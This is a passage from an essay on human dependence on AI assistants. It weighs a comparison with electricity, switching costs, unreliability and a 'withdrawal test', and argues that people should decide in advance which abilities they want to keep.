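Most people couldn't do their jobs without electricity, and few regard this as a failure. Oh and colleagues' participants compared work without AI to life without a dishwasher or a car. The researchers describe the difficulties as signs that people had adapted their work to a new technology, not as personal failings. If the designer is happy to rely on her assistant, it isn't obvious why anyone should object.

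The objection is right that dependence can be a reasonable choice. One participant, a graduate student, said she was a researcher, not a developer, so learning to write code unaided wasn't worth her time. A withdrawal test would show that she can't program without AI, but she could reasonably not mind. The tests establish whether someone has become dependent, but what that person wants partly determines whether the dependence is bad.

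But people can only choose dependence if they know about it, and Oh and colleagues found that participants often underestimated how long their work would take without AI. People also don't always choose freely. One participant's professor told him to use a language model to get paperwork over with, and another said that people who avoid AI only lose out.

Electricity also differs from an assistant in ways that make dependence safer. Any supplier's electricity runs the same lamp, whereas someone who changes assistants may need to teach the new one what the old one knew. A power company can't recommend one accountant over another or cancel a customer's subscription to a rival. Some grids hardly ever fail, and hospitals there still keep generators, while the most popular AI assistants still have frequent disruptions.

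Depending on an AI assistant may not even help a person get more done. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's skills change as they use AI and the AI is sometimes unreliable. In this model, the net productivity gain from more assistance can disappear. This is a theoretical possibility, and it won't apply to every job.

A fair version of the withdrawal test would ask people in advance which abilities they want to keep. The designer might not mind forgetting how to format an invoice but still want to be able to meet a tax deadline and have someone she trusts read a contract. If she loses either of those abilities without noticing, the comparison with electricity doesn't excuse the loss.
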